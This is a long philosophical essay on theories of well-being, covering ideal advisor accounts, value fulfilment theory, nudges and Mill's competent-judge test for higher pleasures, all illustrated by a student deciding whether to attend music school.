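Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an advisor. He held that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. In the same way, the informed filmgoer would want the actual one to look up the time,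 and the mathematician need not want the labourer to spend the afternoon as he himself would.

Rosati (1995) called such theories Ideal Advisor accounts, a name still in use. She noted that they need refinement, because a person might want herself to want things that are not part of her own good. Mira's advisor, for example, might want her to give blood. Only the advisor's wishes for Mira's own sake can count, and separating them from the others is as hard as it was in the case of the friend who gave up the last slice of pizza.

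### What Mira's advisor would want

Mira's advisor knows what the same four years would be like for her with and without the music school. The advisor also knows how late Beethoven sounds to someone who plays it well, and for herself she may want nothing more than to go on playing. But she has to consider what to want for a nineteen-year-old who has played the cello for twelve years without falling in love with it. If Mira would come to love the music in her second year, the advisor would probably want her to go. If Mira would always find practising tedious, the advisor would probably want her to stay at home with her tile-matching games, even though the advisor no longer sees their attraction. The advisor might also want something for her that neither Mira nor the teacher has thought of, such as a summer course.

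Shemmer asks how the advisor is supposed to make these adjustments. If an informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he had a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for him, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

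Shemmer proposes that the advice should be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone whom the actual self has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but the actual self would be unreasonable to do so, and the requirement rules out his advice. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent form of Railton's theory and that, in this form, it clashes with what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

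Railton has a simpler way to keep the advisor on Mira's side. He asks what the advisor would want if she were to find herself in Mira's actual condition. She then has a reason to get it right, since she would be the one spending long hours in the practice room. The advisor must care what happens to herself, but most people do that without a theory of well-being. The answer is less convincing for a person who despises herself, since learning more facts might not make her kinder to herself.

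### Whether one mind can hold every life

Full information about a life seems to include what it is like to live it. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no single advisor could have this information about all the lives a person might lead. She could try to get it from complete and accurate descriptions of lives she hasn't lived, or by experiencing those lives herself.

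Reports may leave out things a person can learn only by experience. A report on a late Beethoven quartet could contain every note and everything listeners have said about it, and Mira might still be astonished when she heard it. If her astonishment would change what she wants, the report left out something relevant.

Living the lives in sequence doesn't work either. Sobel's example is a person's possible first kisses. After experiencing many of them, the advisor can't experience another as someone who has never been kissed. The order of the lives would also affect what she learned from them. If she lives as a cellist first, she will remember playing quartets when she turns to the phone games, and may find them thin, though Mira doesn't. If she lives with the games first, she can judge them more fairly, but she then takes up music after fifty years of games.

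Sobel therefore considers giving the advisor amnesia. She forgets each life before starting the next, so that she comes to it fresh, and recovers all her memories at the end. But by then she has also been a cellist, a nun and a bankrupt, so her opinion of her contentment with the games may be a poor guide to what that contentment was like. Recovering the memories might also drive her mad. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who could stay sane through this would be enough like Mira to set the standard for what is good for her.

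Even a sane advisor might think Mira's life so limited that Mira would be better off dead. People sometimes think this about the life they would have after a severe brain injury, because they compare it with the life they have now. Railton's supposition helps a little, since the advisor must imagine being in Mira's condition, and Mira doesn't feel that anything is missing. But the advisor still judges what she imagines by her own attitudes, and she may know that Mira is content without thinking Mira's life is good.

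Sobel, himself a subjectivist, has become more hopeful about answering his own objection. In a postscript to the paper, published in *From Valuing to Value* (2016), he suggests that one mind may not need to hold so much experience. It might be enough to compare possible lives in pairs, without comparing every life with every other. One informed Mira could compare going to the school with staying at home, and another could compare staying at home with training as a nurse. Bramble, reviewing the book, doubts that such comparisons would produce a reasonably detailed ranking. One reason to share his doubt is that different minds would make the comparisons. If one prefers the school to home, another prefers home to nursing, and a third prefers nursing to the school, no life ranks first.

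The postscript also suggests that each life could be scored separately, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it. A life might score 74 percent, whatever the alternatives were like. Bramble replies that a person's preferences about her life are hardly well informed unless she knows a good deal about the other lives she might have led. Like Lin's proposal, this one avoids the problem of the overloaded advisor by not relying on an advisor.

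These difficulties matter less to someone who wants the advisor only as evidence. crazy88 and the co-author take up Sobel's objections because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They point out that a method for finding out what is good for people can be useful without being perfect. They imagine simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain in a sort of parliament. Nobody needs amnesia, because no version has to live more than one life. The parliament might still get things wrong, since no version has the experience to judge every life. Such mistakes are tolerable in a source of evidence, but they would be impossible if the parliament's verdict were what made a life good.

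### Why Mira should listen to her

Rosati first supposes that an Ideal Advisor is possible and asks what authority the advisor would have. Rosati doesn't think the resonance requirement is met just because the informed Mira would care about music. The fact that her informed self would want her to play must also matter to the actual Mira when she is calm and has the ordinary information available to her. It might not, because Mira could say that her informed self isn't really her.

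The advisor would have to differ from the actual person emotionally as well as intellectually. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. But if she has no empathy, she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to. Rosati also argues that so many changes might give the advisor traits the actual person would find repugnant.

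Sobel thinks advice of this kind is less alien than it sounds. Visitors to a town ask residents who seem to share their tastes which restaurants are good. It would be very strange for them to refuse to ask because the desires they formed in response would be threateningly foreign. And if someone would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, the ice cream already suits her. This is a good reply when the information only helps a person satisfy the tastes she has, but it is weaker when gaining the information changes those tastes. If Mira could appreciate late Beethoven only after training had made her a different sort of listener, her teacher would be advising her to change, as someone recommending a religion does, rather than helping her find something she would already like.

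Rosati concedes that the advisor needn't be the same person as Mira in the ordinary sense. The advisor can have authority if her standpoint addresses the concerns that made Mira want a better-informed view. If Mira is wondering whether she would be lonely at the school, an advisor who knows the answer can help her, however much else the advisor knows. It is less clear why Mira should defer if she isn't wondering about anything.

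Rosati also argues that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Mira is afraid of failing and wishes she weren't, the advisor can take the wish into account, even if the fear is stronger at the moment.

Rosati then argues that the idea of an Ideal Advisor is incoherent. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness changes what a person likes, because either life will develop some of her sensibilities and stifle others. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to have no settled personality from which to prefer one to the other.

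Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such a person to be impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require the advisor to know everything. An advisor who need only know what the person herself is capable of knowing would be more ordinary, and Rosati might accept her. One such advisor is Mira at nineteen, rested and honest with herself, after a week of sitting in on classes. She has a personality and is recognisably Mira. But she could still be wrong about a great deal, including whether she would love the music by her second year, and the theory was supposed to correct such mistakes.

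### The manner of telling, and too many selves

Velleman (1988) and Loeb both argue that a person's informed desires depend on how she gets the information. Mira could read that a third of the students at music school develop pain in their hands, or she could watch a film of one of them trying to open a jar. Neither would mislead her, and both could convey the same fact, but the film might put her off and the figure might not. The order could also matter, if whatever she learned last stayed with her. The patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy faced the same difficulty. Knowing everything doesn't remove it, because a person can learn the same facts in many ways.

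Brandt asked for vivid presentation, but a film and a well-written paragraph can be vivid in different ways. A defender could ask what Mira would want after meeting the facts in every form and order, though her desires might never settle. Sobel's account of why we idealise suggests a better answer. If the information is meant to show Mira what an option would really be like, the right presentation is the one that gives the most accurate impression of it. A film that makes the pain look constant when it comes once a month is misleading. This answer works well for experiences but less well for facts that Mira would never experience, such as a small risk that doesn't come about, because no feeling accurately represents a one in fifty chance.

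There may also be too many ideal selves. Ignorance hides good options as well as bad ones, so information that rules out a few lives for Mira will reveal many more. She likes quiet, small groups of friends, and getting steadily better at things. With these tastes, one fully informed Mira might become a cellist, another might design games, and a third might restore furniture. Each starts from the actual Mira, knows all the facts and makes no mistakes, yet they want different things for her. Sobel made a related complaint about time. The informed Mira of nineteen and the informed Mira of fifty may also disagree.

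An ideal self's closeness to the actual Mira isn't obviously a merit, even if it seems a natural reason to prefer that self. The reason for idealising was that the actual Mira may be mistaken or unaware of what she would love. The ideal selves could vote, but if the three of them rank the options differently, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or Mira could decide for herself which of them to trust. This is roughly what reflective people do when they ask what sort of person they want to be, and it would restore much of the authority she lost under the theory, but she would be making that choice uninformed.

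A defender can also accept that there is often no single answer. If one fully informed Mira would recommend the cello and another would recommend furniture, perhaps both lives would be good for her and neither better. That seems true of many young people. This reply is harder to accept when one informed self thinks a life would be wonderful for her and another thinks the same life would be dreadful.

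### A more modest standard

Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, keeps the idea that well-being is an ideal rooted in a person's psychology but drops the requirement of full information. Her value fulfilment theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils what she values, provided that those values suit her emotionally, can be realised together and are ones she sees as making her life go well. Valuing something involves more than wanting it. For example, a woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital and takes all this into account when she asks how her life is going.

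Tiberius can explain how people go wrong without imagining anyone who knows everything. A person with anorexia may value thinness above all, but pursuing it conflicts with her health and eventually with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any value. Jane values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. She might realise the same values through another art. A friend needs to know Jane fairly well to see this, but doesn't need to have lived as both a novelist and a potter to compare them.

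Jane's many possible selves are not a problem for the theory, because it doesn't give her a single best life. Tiberius thinks each person has a set of lives that are roughly equally full of value, and that the set changes as she makes choices. Someone choosing between medicine and law at twenty may have equally good prospects in both, but after twenty years as a lawyer her prospects in medicine are different.

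Tiberius is also cautious about acting on it. She thinks a helper may sometimes discount or override a person's values if they are truly harmful and the person is able to change, and if the helper knows enough and has the right relationship with her. That depends on trust, intimacy, skill in raising difficult subjects and how far the two people share their lives. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else and still be in no position to give advice. The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive, and coercion needs far more justification than a frank conversation. The judgement can be hard, as in the case of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. A friend may want him to find another church. But if Joe can't stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or doesn't care much about romance, leaving may be worse for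 him. He may also conclude that his friend has never understood his faith.

Applied to Mira, the theory starts from what she already cares about. Her teacher has a reasonable argument if she values accomplishment and has been avoiding it because she is afraid of auditions, but a weak one if she mostly values quiet and her friends. The theory is less helpful on whether she should come to value something new. Savita, who grew up believing that women should be subservient, is a harder case. Her hunger is bad for her health, which she presumably values, but if her husband fed her properly, her values might suit her and fit together well enough. Most people would still think that something was wrong with her life, and Tiberius would have to find the fault in how her values fit together or how they feel to her.

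### Nudges and the error-free chooser

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a version of the informed-self view into public policy. A nudge changes how a choice is set up so that people predictably choose differently, without banning any option or greatly changing its price. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out, or a cafeteria might put the fruit before the cake. Unlike Conly, Thaler and Sunstein would leave cigarettes on sale. They say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but they also think people often make decisions they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. So the judgement they have in mind isn't always the one people make when they choose.

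Economists had reason to want such a standard because, as Thoma (2020) explains, one who wants to measure welfare without being paternalistic can't simply infer it from choices that change with context. A common response is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes a human being is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's coherent preferences when she tries to act on them.

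They object that there need be no such agent. Suppose a man takes whichever comes first on the counter, the cake or the fruit. He may know how many calories are in the cake and how it will taste, yet have no underlying preference for the layout to interfere with. With unlimited intelligence and self-control, he could work out the consequences of either choice perfectly and carry out whatever he decided, but these abilities would not settle how much he should care about his waistline compared with his lunch. His choice might still depend on which he noticed first, and that need not be an error.

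In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman's comment on the paper, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. A later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then describe what a person's attitudes would be if they were coherent, without anyone inside her already holding them. An ideal advisor doesn't have to exist inside Mira either, since Railton needed only a truth about what she would want. But coherence alone doesn't settle what the man at the counter should eat, because he could become coherent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

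The phrase "as judged by themselves" is clearest when something keeps people from acting on settled aims. An employee who has filled in the pension form three times and forgotten to send it would judge automatic enrolment good for her both before and after it happened. For someone with no settled view, the nudge may create the judgement that is supposed to justify it. If Mira's school enrolled every successful applicant who didn't write to decline, she might go and be glad she went. If it required a letter to accept, she might stay at home and be just as glad. She would then approve of whichever policy the school had used, so the school would have to choose on some other ground.

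## The view that the most experienced judges decide

If Mira would be glad of either outcome, the school could ask people who know both kinds of life. Unlike an ideal advisor, such people exist. Many people play string quartets and also play games on their phones, and they can say which they prefer. On the experienced-judge view, the preferences of people who know the alternatives and can appreciate them settle what is good. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this view, but Plato used the same kind of argument more than two thousand years earlier.

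### Plato's philosopher as judge

In the ninth book of the *Republic*, Socrates asks which kind of life is most pleasant. He divides people into three types. The money-lover cares most about profit and what it buys, the honour-lover about winning and being admired, and the philosopher about learning the truth. Each praises his own life. The money-lover thinks honour and learning are worthless unless they pay. The honour-lover finds money vulgar and thinks learning is nonsense unless it brings distinction. The philosopher regards the other two kinds of pleasure as necessities he would gladly do without. As McAleer stresses in *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, they disagree only about which life is most pleasant, so the philosopher can't win by saying that his pleasures are nobler.

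Socrates proposes to decide by experience, wisdom and reason, and argues that the philosopher has the most of all three. The philosopher has known the pleasures of eating and gain since childhood, and people honour him, as they honour the others, if he succeeds in his aims. Neither of the others has experienced the pleasure of philosophical contemplation. The philosopher is also the only one whose experience comes with wisdom, and judging requires argument, which is the philosopher's work. Socrates concludes that the philosopher speaks with authority when he praises his own life.

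McAleer doubts that the philosopher has all this experience. Philosophers may deserve honour, but someone who never receives it doesn't know what it is like. They seem unlikely to receive it, since earlier in the *Republic* one of Socrates' companions predicts that people will grab weapons and rush at anyone who proposes making philosophers kings. Bankers and plumbers also enjoy solving hard problems, so philosophers aren't the only people who know the pleasures of the mind.

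Even a philosopher who became rich and famous would not know what it is like to enjoy money as a money-lover does. Franklin, in *Pleasure and Subjectivity in the Republic IX ‘Authority Argument’*, points out that for Plato each type of person enjoys everything in a different way, depending on what rules that person's soul. The honour-lover feels degraded by making a profit, even while she enjoys it. A glutton and a philosopher may like the same dish, but the glutton thinks it the best thing life has to offer, while the philosopher thinks it a meagre pleasure compared with learning. Nobody can enjoy money as a money-lover does without becoming one, so the philosopher's long experience tells him only how the other pleasures feel to a philosopher.

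Some of Plato's defenders, including Julia Annas and C. D. C. Reeve, reply that he is comparing whole lives. Tastes in food may be personal, but a sensible and experienced person can tell whether a pleasure will last a lifetime or become boring, and what pains come with it. This is plausible when the philosopher's life is compared with a drug addict's. Franklin thinks it fails for a successful executive who likes making money and spends it on a comfortable life for her family. She would find philosophy charmless and often painful, however long she kept at it, so she hasn't miscalculated when she concludes that she enjoys her own life more.

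Franklin's solution is to fault the executive's enjoyment rather than her arithmetic. He compares her to a teenager whose parent insists that Beethoven offers greater pleasures than Taylor Swift. The teenager clearly enjoys Swift more. But perhaps a piece of music holds a certain amount of pleasure, and listeners can take more or less from it than it holds. An expert might hear a sonata better than a novice and so take all the pleasure in it. Franklin calls an experience apt when it reflects how pleasant its object really is, and he thinks Plato relies on the philosopher because the philosopher's experiences are the most apt. He concedes that Plato doesn't defend this until his next argument, where Plato defines pleasure as being filled with what is appropriate to our nature and locates our true nature in reason.

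Even if the most experienced judges are right about which activities are better, it doesn't follow that the philosopher's life would be better for the executive. A late Beethoven quartet might offer far more pleasure than a tile-matching game, but if Mira would only ever get a little of that pleasure, the rest would do her no good. Her teacher would have to show that Mira could learn to get more, or that missing it is bad for her even if she never notices.

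### Aristotle's good person

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, chooses the judge by good character rather than by how many pleasures they have tried. Sweet things don't taste sweet to a man with a fever, and a weak man and a fit one may disagree about what is hot. We go by the healthy person in these cases, and Aristotle thinks we should do the same with pleasure. What seems pleasant to the good person really is pleasant, because "virtue and the good man as such are the measure of each thing". What corrupt people enjoy is pleasant only to them and to others in their condition. Powerful people spend their leisure on amusements, but Aristotle doesn't take this as evidence that amusements are best. People who have never tasted a pure and generous pleasure may take refuge in bodily ones, but that doesn't show bodily pleasures are better, since boys also think that what they value is best.

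Franklin's difficulty about character changes if good character is like good health. A good character would then help a person perceive pleasures accurately, and she wouldn't need to have enjoyed cruelty to know that there is nothing good in it. But we can check a man's health by taking his temperature, without asking him whether honey tastes sweet. It is less obvious how to tell that someone has a healthy character without looking at what she enjoys.

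Aristotle seems to treat the good person's verdict as evidence of what is good, although calling her a measure might suggest that her verdict makes things good. He says that the pleasure proper to a worthy activity is good and the pleasure proper to an unworthy one is bad, so the worth of the activity comes first and the good person responds to it.

Mira isn't corrupt, and there is nothing shameful about matching tiles. Aristotle would allow her the games as a rest from more serious activity. But he thinks it would be silly to work and suffer hardship all one's life for amusement. He would object to a life arranged around the games whether or not she enjoyed them.

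He also observes that people who enjoy geometry understand it better, which is a reason to choose enthusiasts as judges. But he notes that people who love the flute can't follow an argument if they overhear someone playing one. Loving one activity can make a person worse at attending to another, so the keenest musician may be a poor judge of all other activities.

### Mill's test, clause by clause

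When Mill was writing, critics of utilitarianism called it a doctrine fit for swine because it held that life has no higher end than pleasure. Jeremy Bentham had given them some encouragement by remarking that, prejudice apart, push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable if it gives more pleasure (quoted in Gibbs, *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, 1986). Utilitarians could answer that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), accepts that answer but adds that some kinds of pleasure are better in themselves, regardless of quantity. He says the better of two pleasures is the one to which "all or almost all" people who have experienced both give "a decided preference", provided they don't prefer it out of moral obligation.

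The judges must first be acquainted with both pleasures. This rules out anyone who has heard Beethoven only in a lift, and also a cellist who has glanced at a phone game once. The judges must also be, in Mill's words, "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both. This rules out a bored husband who has sat through a hundred concerts but can't enjoy music. The word "equally" also excludes many enthusiasts. Mira knows the cello after twelve years of lessons, but she may not meet this condition. Her teacher may not either, if the teacher can't see what anyone likes about the games. Mill later adds that the best judges have a habit of observing themselves.

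The clause about moral obligation excludes a judge who picks up a book of poems because he thinks idleness is a sin. Mill also sets consequences aside, so it doesn't count if someone prefers practising because it leads to a job. The remaining preferences should be for one pleasure over another, "merely as a pleasure".

He then has to say how many judges must agree. The test first requires "all or almost all", but two pages later a majority is enough when the judges differ, and its verdict is final. If ninety-eight judges in a hundred agree, the two who don't may well have misunderstood something, but a majority of fifty-one overrules nearly half of the people who were supposed to know best.

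Mill defends relying on judges at all by arguing that there is nobody else to ask. Even Bentham needs to know which of two pains is sharper or which of two pleasures is more intense, and only people who have felt both can tell him. Mill thinks that if we trust them about intensity, we should also trust them about quality.

### Refusing to be a pig, and knowing both sides

Mill writes that few human creatures would agree to become one of the lower animals, even if promised all the pleasure an animal can have. Almost everyone would refuse, including people who have never read a book, though none of them has lived as an animal. A little later he says that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both. Most people's opinions may not count in this second comparison,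 because most people may not know both sides.

Mill treats these appeals as one, but they rely on different people and support different conclusions. The refusal to become a pig suggests that people value having human faculties. It doesn't count against Mira's games, which also require those faculties. Gibbs says much the same about push-pin, whose players enjoy using their wits to beat an opponent. He adds that gambling and telling jokes take some intelligence and imagination, and that only a rational being can gloat over someone's misfortune. Nearly everyone may agree that a human life is better than a pig's and still disagree about how to spend one. To rank a quartet above a tile-matching game, Mill needs the judgement of the smaller group who know both, and they may not agree.

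The refusal also concerns whole ways of living. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, suggests that Mill may have been wrong to move from comparing two pleasures to comparing two modes of existence. He is responding partly to Kristin Schaupp, who points out that someone who can both read and enjoy food has more variety than someone who can only enjoy food. She might refuse to give up reading because she wants to keep that variety, not because she thinks reading is the better pleasure. Saunders replies that a fair test would offer some of one pleasure against some of the other. In Mira's case, the judges should compare an evening of quartets with an evening of games. We would learn very little about the music if they chose between having both for life and having only the games.

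The judges would also need to know which games and which music they were comparing. Saunders gives the example of two people drinking sparkling wine, one for the bubbles and the light-headedness, the other to savour the flavours and plan a menu around them. They may be enjoying different pleasures from the same bottle. He thinks a pleasure can be higher only in relation to another pleasure. Playing late Beethoven badly at the end of a long day might rank below a game that Mira plays with great skill.

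### Seventy judges against thirty

Suppose a hundred people meet all of Mill's conditions for judging quartets against tile-matching games, and seventy prefer the quartets while thirty prefer the games. Mira, who in this case did go to the music school and came to enjoy late Beethoven as much as anyone, is one of the thirty. Seventy isn't "almost all", so Mill's opening formula gives no result. Under his later rule the majority's judgement is final, so the quartets are the better pleasure. It is still unclear why they would be better for Mira, who prefers the games.

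Mill can't dismiss Mira as he dismisses the fool, because she knows both sides. R. C. Cross and A. D. Woozley had complained that Plato assumes there is one pleasantest life, whatever individuals like. Gibbs replies that Plato and Mill do consult individual likes and dislikes, but only those of people with the experience and discernment to judge. This reply doesn't help Mill here, because Mira has both and the majority still overrules her.

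The majority would be very strong evidence if all hundred judges were trying to detect the same fact. Suppose that one of the two pleasures is better for everybody, that each judge has only a 60 percent chance of identifying it, and that the judges decide independently. If we start with no idea which is better, a vote of seventy to thirty for the quartets makes the odds in their favour about eleven million to one. Mira should then conclude that she has made a mistake, as she would if seventy out of a hundred people counted the chairs in a hall and got a different number from hers.

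But different pleasures might be better for different people. In that case each judge is reporting only on herself, and the vote indicates how many people are better suited to each pleasure. It bears on Mira only by suggesting how likely she is to have misjudged her own case. Suppose that judges are right about themselves nine times in ten, that they are equally likely to err in either direction, and that 700 out of 1,000 prefer the quartets. We would expect that vote if the quartets were better for 750 of them and the games for 250. Of the 750, 75 would mistakenly prefer the games, and of the 250, 225 would correctly prefer them. So 225 of the 300 judges who prefer the games are right, and Mira, who shares their preference, has a 75 percent chance of being right too. That is lower than the 90 percent she would have assumed without the vote, which gives her some reason to doubt herself but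 not enough to change her mind.

If judges are right about themselves only eight times in ten, Mira has a 44 percent chance of being right by the same calculation, and she should probably side with the majority. Her chance reaches 50 percent when judges are right about themselves about 82 percent of the time. So even if what is good differs from person to person, a large majority can outweigh a competent judge's opinion of her own case, but only if competent judges are wrong about themselves fairly often. Mill chose judges who know both pleasures and observe themselves carefully, and the more reliable this makes them, the less reason Mira has to defer to the other seventy.

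Mill's comparison with pain also supports Mira. Perhaps seventy in a hundred people who have had both toothache and earache find toothache worse, but someone whose earaches have always been worse isn't mistaken about her own pain.

The vote might matter more to Mira at nineteen, when she is still deciding whether to go to music school. She has no verdict of her own yet, and learning that seven in ten people who can enjoy both prefer the quartets gives her some useful evidence. But the hundred judges all learned to enjoy the music. They don't include people who went to music school, hated it and left, and she might turn out to be one of those people.

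On the constitutive reading, the majority's preference makes the quartets better, so none of these estimates is needed. Saunders reports that Elijah Millgram reads Mill this way, and Mill's wording gives this reading some support, since he offers the test as an answer to what makes one pleasure more valuable than another. Saunders himself prefers the evidential reading. When an experienced judge prefers something, we ordinarily suppose she has noticed that it is better. Mill does speak of judges deciding and determining, but a court can decide whether a man committed a burglary without its decision making him a burglar.

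The constitutive reading has a strange consequence for Mira. If a coach crash killed forty-one of the seventy judges who prefer quartets, the games would win by thirty votes to twenty-nine and become better for her, although nothing about her or the games had changed. A defender could count everyone who might have become a competent judge, not just those alive today. But the number of people who might have existed has no limit, and it isn't clear what a majority of them would be.

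The evidential reading avoids this, but it leaves open what the judges have noticed. Michael Hauskeller, whose criticism Saunders discusses, complains that "quality" is only a placeholder for being more valuable, and that Mill never explains what makes the better pleasures better. We can explain why one car is better than another by pointing to its speed or safety. Saunders thinks Mill does explain this when he describes a sense of dignity that makes some pleasures seem beneath us. If Saunders is right, the judges are authorities on what is good for Mira only if that dignity matters for her as well as for them.

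### Whether enough of a lower pleasure could make up for it

Mill says that if competent judges would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another, we can call the preferred pleasure so superior in quality that quantity is almost irrelevant. Critics have taken this to mean that every higher pleasure outranks any amount of a lower one, and have found that claim easy to ridicule. Schaupp doubts that people would give up chocolate for books, and Hauskeller doubts that they would give up sex for opera.

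Saunders answers that Mill's sentence begins with "if", so Mill is saying what to conclude if judges refuse every offer, not predicting that they will. Elsewhere Mill mentions measuring quality against quantity, which would be pointless if quality always outweighed quantity. Saunders gives the example of choosing between a small glass of good wine and twice as much of a worse wine. A wine lover might take the small glass if the difference in quality is great and the large one if it is slight. He also imagines a committee assessing the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who wrote one famous paper in 1963 and nothing else of note. The committee might prefer a candidate with many papers that are nearly as good, but not one with only ordinary undergraduate essays, however many there were.

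Gibbs attributes to Mill the stronger claim that poetry is better than push-pin even when it gives less pleasure. In a diary entry of 1854, Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower". Gibbs notes that Mill never considers whether there are exceptions. A very hungry person might prefer a pound of plain Cheddar to an ounce of Roquefort, or to a philosophical conversation.

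Mill does assert unconditionally that people with developed faculties would not exchange them for the most complete satisfaction of the desires they share with a fool. But that exchange would be permanent. A cellist could refuse to give up her love of music for any number of games, and still prefer a game to a quartet after six hours of rehearsal. Saunders likewise allows that someone who has read poetry all afternoon may reasonably turn to chocolate cake. Mill's assertion is believable if it is about permanent loss, but then it doesn't show that an hour of music is worth more than any number of hours of games. Riley's defence of an absolute ban on paternalism needed at least one pleasure that no amount of any other kind could outweigh, and on Saunders's reading Mill allows for such pleasures but isn't committed to them.

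Mira would in any case need to know more than which pleasure ranks higher. Mill thinks the judges' preferences can also show how much of one pleasure is worth a given amount of the other, so she could ask them how many evenings of games they would trade for an evening of quartets. One might say two and another twenty. If practising left her time for only one good evening of quartets a month, a judge who says two would tell her to play games all week.

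### Judges who go back

Many people who love poetry at twenty no longer read it at fifty. They seem to be competent judges who have known both higher and lower pleasures and chosen the lower. Mill replies that some of them choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, though they know it is the lesser one, just as people eat and drink too much though they know health matters more. Others have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he calls "a very tender plant" that dies in most young people if their work and company give it no exercise. By the time they devote themselves to lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy any other kind, so they are no longer competent judges. He doubts whether anyone equally able to enjoy both has ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

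This could make the test impossible to fail. If thirty of Mill's hundred judges prefer the games, he can say that those thirty must have lost their capacity for music, which leaves seventy judges who all agree.

Mill doesn't have to argue in that way, because there are other signs that someone has lost a capacity. A former violinist may find that music no longer moves her and that she can't follow a piece she once knew by heart. Another violinist may still enjoy playing, notice everything in a performance and be moved by it, but choose games on most evenings. Mill could reasonably disqualify the first violinist but not the second. His explanation also implies that people who still have time for music, and company to enjoy it with, will rarely abandon it, so he would be wrong if many of them did.

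The rule also has to apply in both directions. Someone who has devoted her life to quartets may have lost any ability she had to enjoy an idle game, just as Aristotle's flute-lovers lose the ability to follow an argument. Mill describes at length how people lose their taste for higher pleasures but never considers that cultivated people might lose their taste for simple ones. Disqualifying both groups would leave him with fewer judges, and we can't assume that they would divide as the original hundred did.

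### Pride and dignity

The judges may prefer quartets because they like being the sort of people who play them. Mill considers several explanations of why people won't sink to a lower way of life, including pride, the love of liberty and the love of power, and settles on "a sense of dignity". But his test excludes only preferences that come from moral obligation. If a judge chooses the quartet because he would be embarrassed to spend an evening matching tiles, his preference still counts, even if he would enjoy the tiles more. Hauskeller accepts that many people would rather be Socrates than a fool, but he thinks this has to do with nobility, not pleasure.

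Mill would answer that dignity isn't separate from happiness. He distinguishes being happy from being content, and says that a fool is easily contented because he wants little. Someone with a strong sense of dignity could never be happy living in a way that offends it, however many of her other desires were satisfied. Gibbs thinks this brings Mill close to Aristotle, since it makes happiness consist mainly in using and developing our distinctively human faculties.

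A sense of dignity explains well why the judges would be unhappy if they gave up music, but it is a much weaker reason to think that Mira would be. Mill says that everyone has this sense in some form, but that it is strong only in some people. If Mira feels no indignity in playing games, the judges' embarrassment doesn't make the games worse for her. Her teacher might reply that she ought to feel indignity, but that relies on a claim about what is worthy of a human being, which the judges' experience of the two pleasures doesn't establish.

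One could try to remove pride from the vote by asking people how much they enjoyed each evening while it lasted, instead of which kind of evening they would choose. This would help if the judges were only showing off. But it would be unfair to someone whose enjoyment of a quartet includes the feeling of doing something worthwhile, because that feeling is part of her experience of the evening.

### Nobody has lived the pig's life

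Mill claims that a human being knows both sides of the comparison with the pig. People do eat, sleep and lie in the sun, but they do so with human minds, and know that they could be doing something else. No human judge has experienced these pleasures as a creature that has never wanted anything more. To a lesser degree, Socrates also lacks the fool's experience, unless he can remember being a fool himself.

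Plato suggests a possible reply. In the argument before the one about the three types, he looks for someone to judge how happy a tyrant is, and says that the right person can enter into another's character in thought. McAleer explains that such a judge needn't become a drug addict to assess an addict's life. On Plato's account, a philosopher can do this because he understands what goodness itself is. Readers who doubt that anyone has such knowledge may prefer another of Plato's requirements, that the judge should have lived in the same house as the tyrant and seen him with his family. Such a judge could notice that the tyrant was frightened, friendless and never satisfied. These facts count against the tyrant's life whatever it feels like to be him. But a farmer who watches a contented pig as closely will find no such faults, and won't learn how pleasant the pig's life feels to the pig.

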